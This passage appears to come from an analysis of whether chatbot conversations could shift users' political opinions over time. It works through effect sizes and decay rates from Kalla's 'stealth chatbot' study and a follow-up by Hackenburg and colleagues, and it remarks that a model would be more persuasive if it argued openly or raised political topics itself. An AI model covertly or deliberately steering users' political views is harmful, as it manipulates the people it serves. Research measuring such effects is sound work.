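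Kalla's result is the most direct evidence against a large drift in opinion through ordinary chatbot use. If users moved by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, about 93% of the accumulated effect would have to persist through each period for the total to reach half a standard deviation. At that rate, 68% of an effect would remain after ten months, but only 14% remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. A drift that large would require effects to fade much more slowly, or a chatbot several times as persuasive as Kalla's stealth chatbot.

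The most likely way to make a model more persuasive would be to let it argue openly or raise political topics itself, since one open conversation moved Kalla's participants about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Some people might choose to have such a conversation every week. If each conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations and the effects added up, they would pass half a standard deviation within two weeks. The effects must diminish at some point, because the total would otherwise soon become absurdly large, but nobody has measured when this happens.
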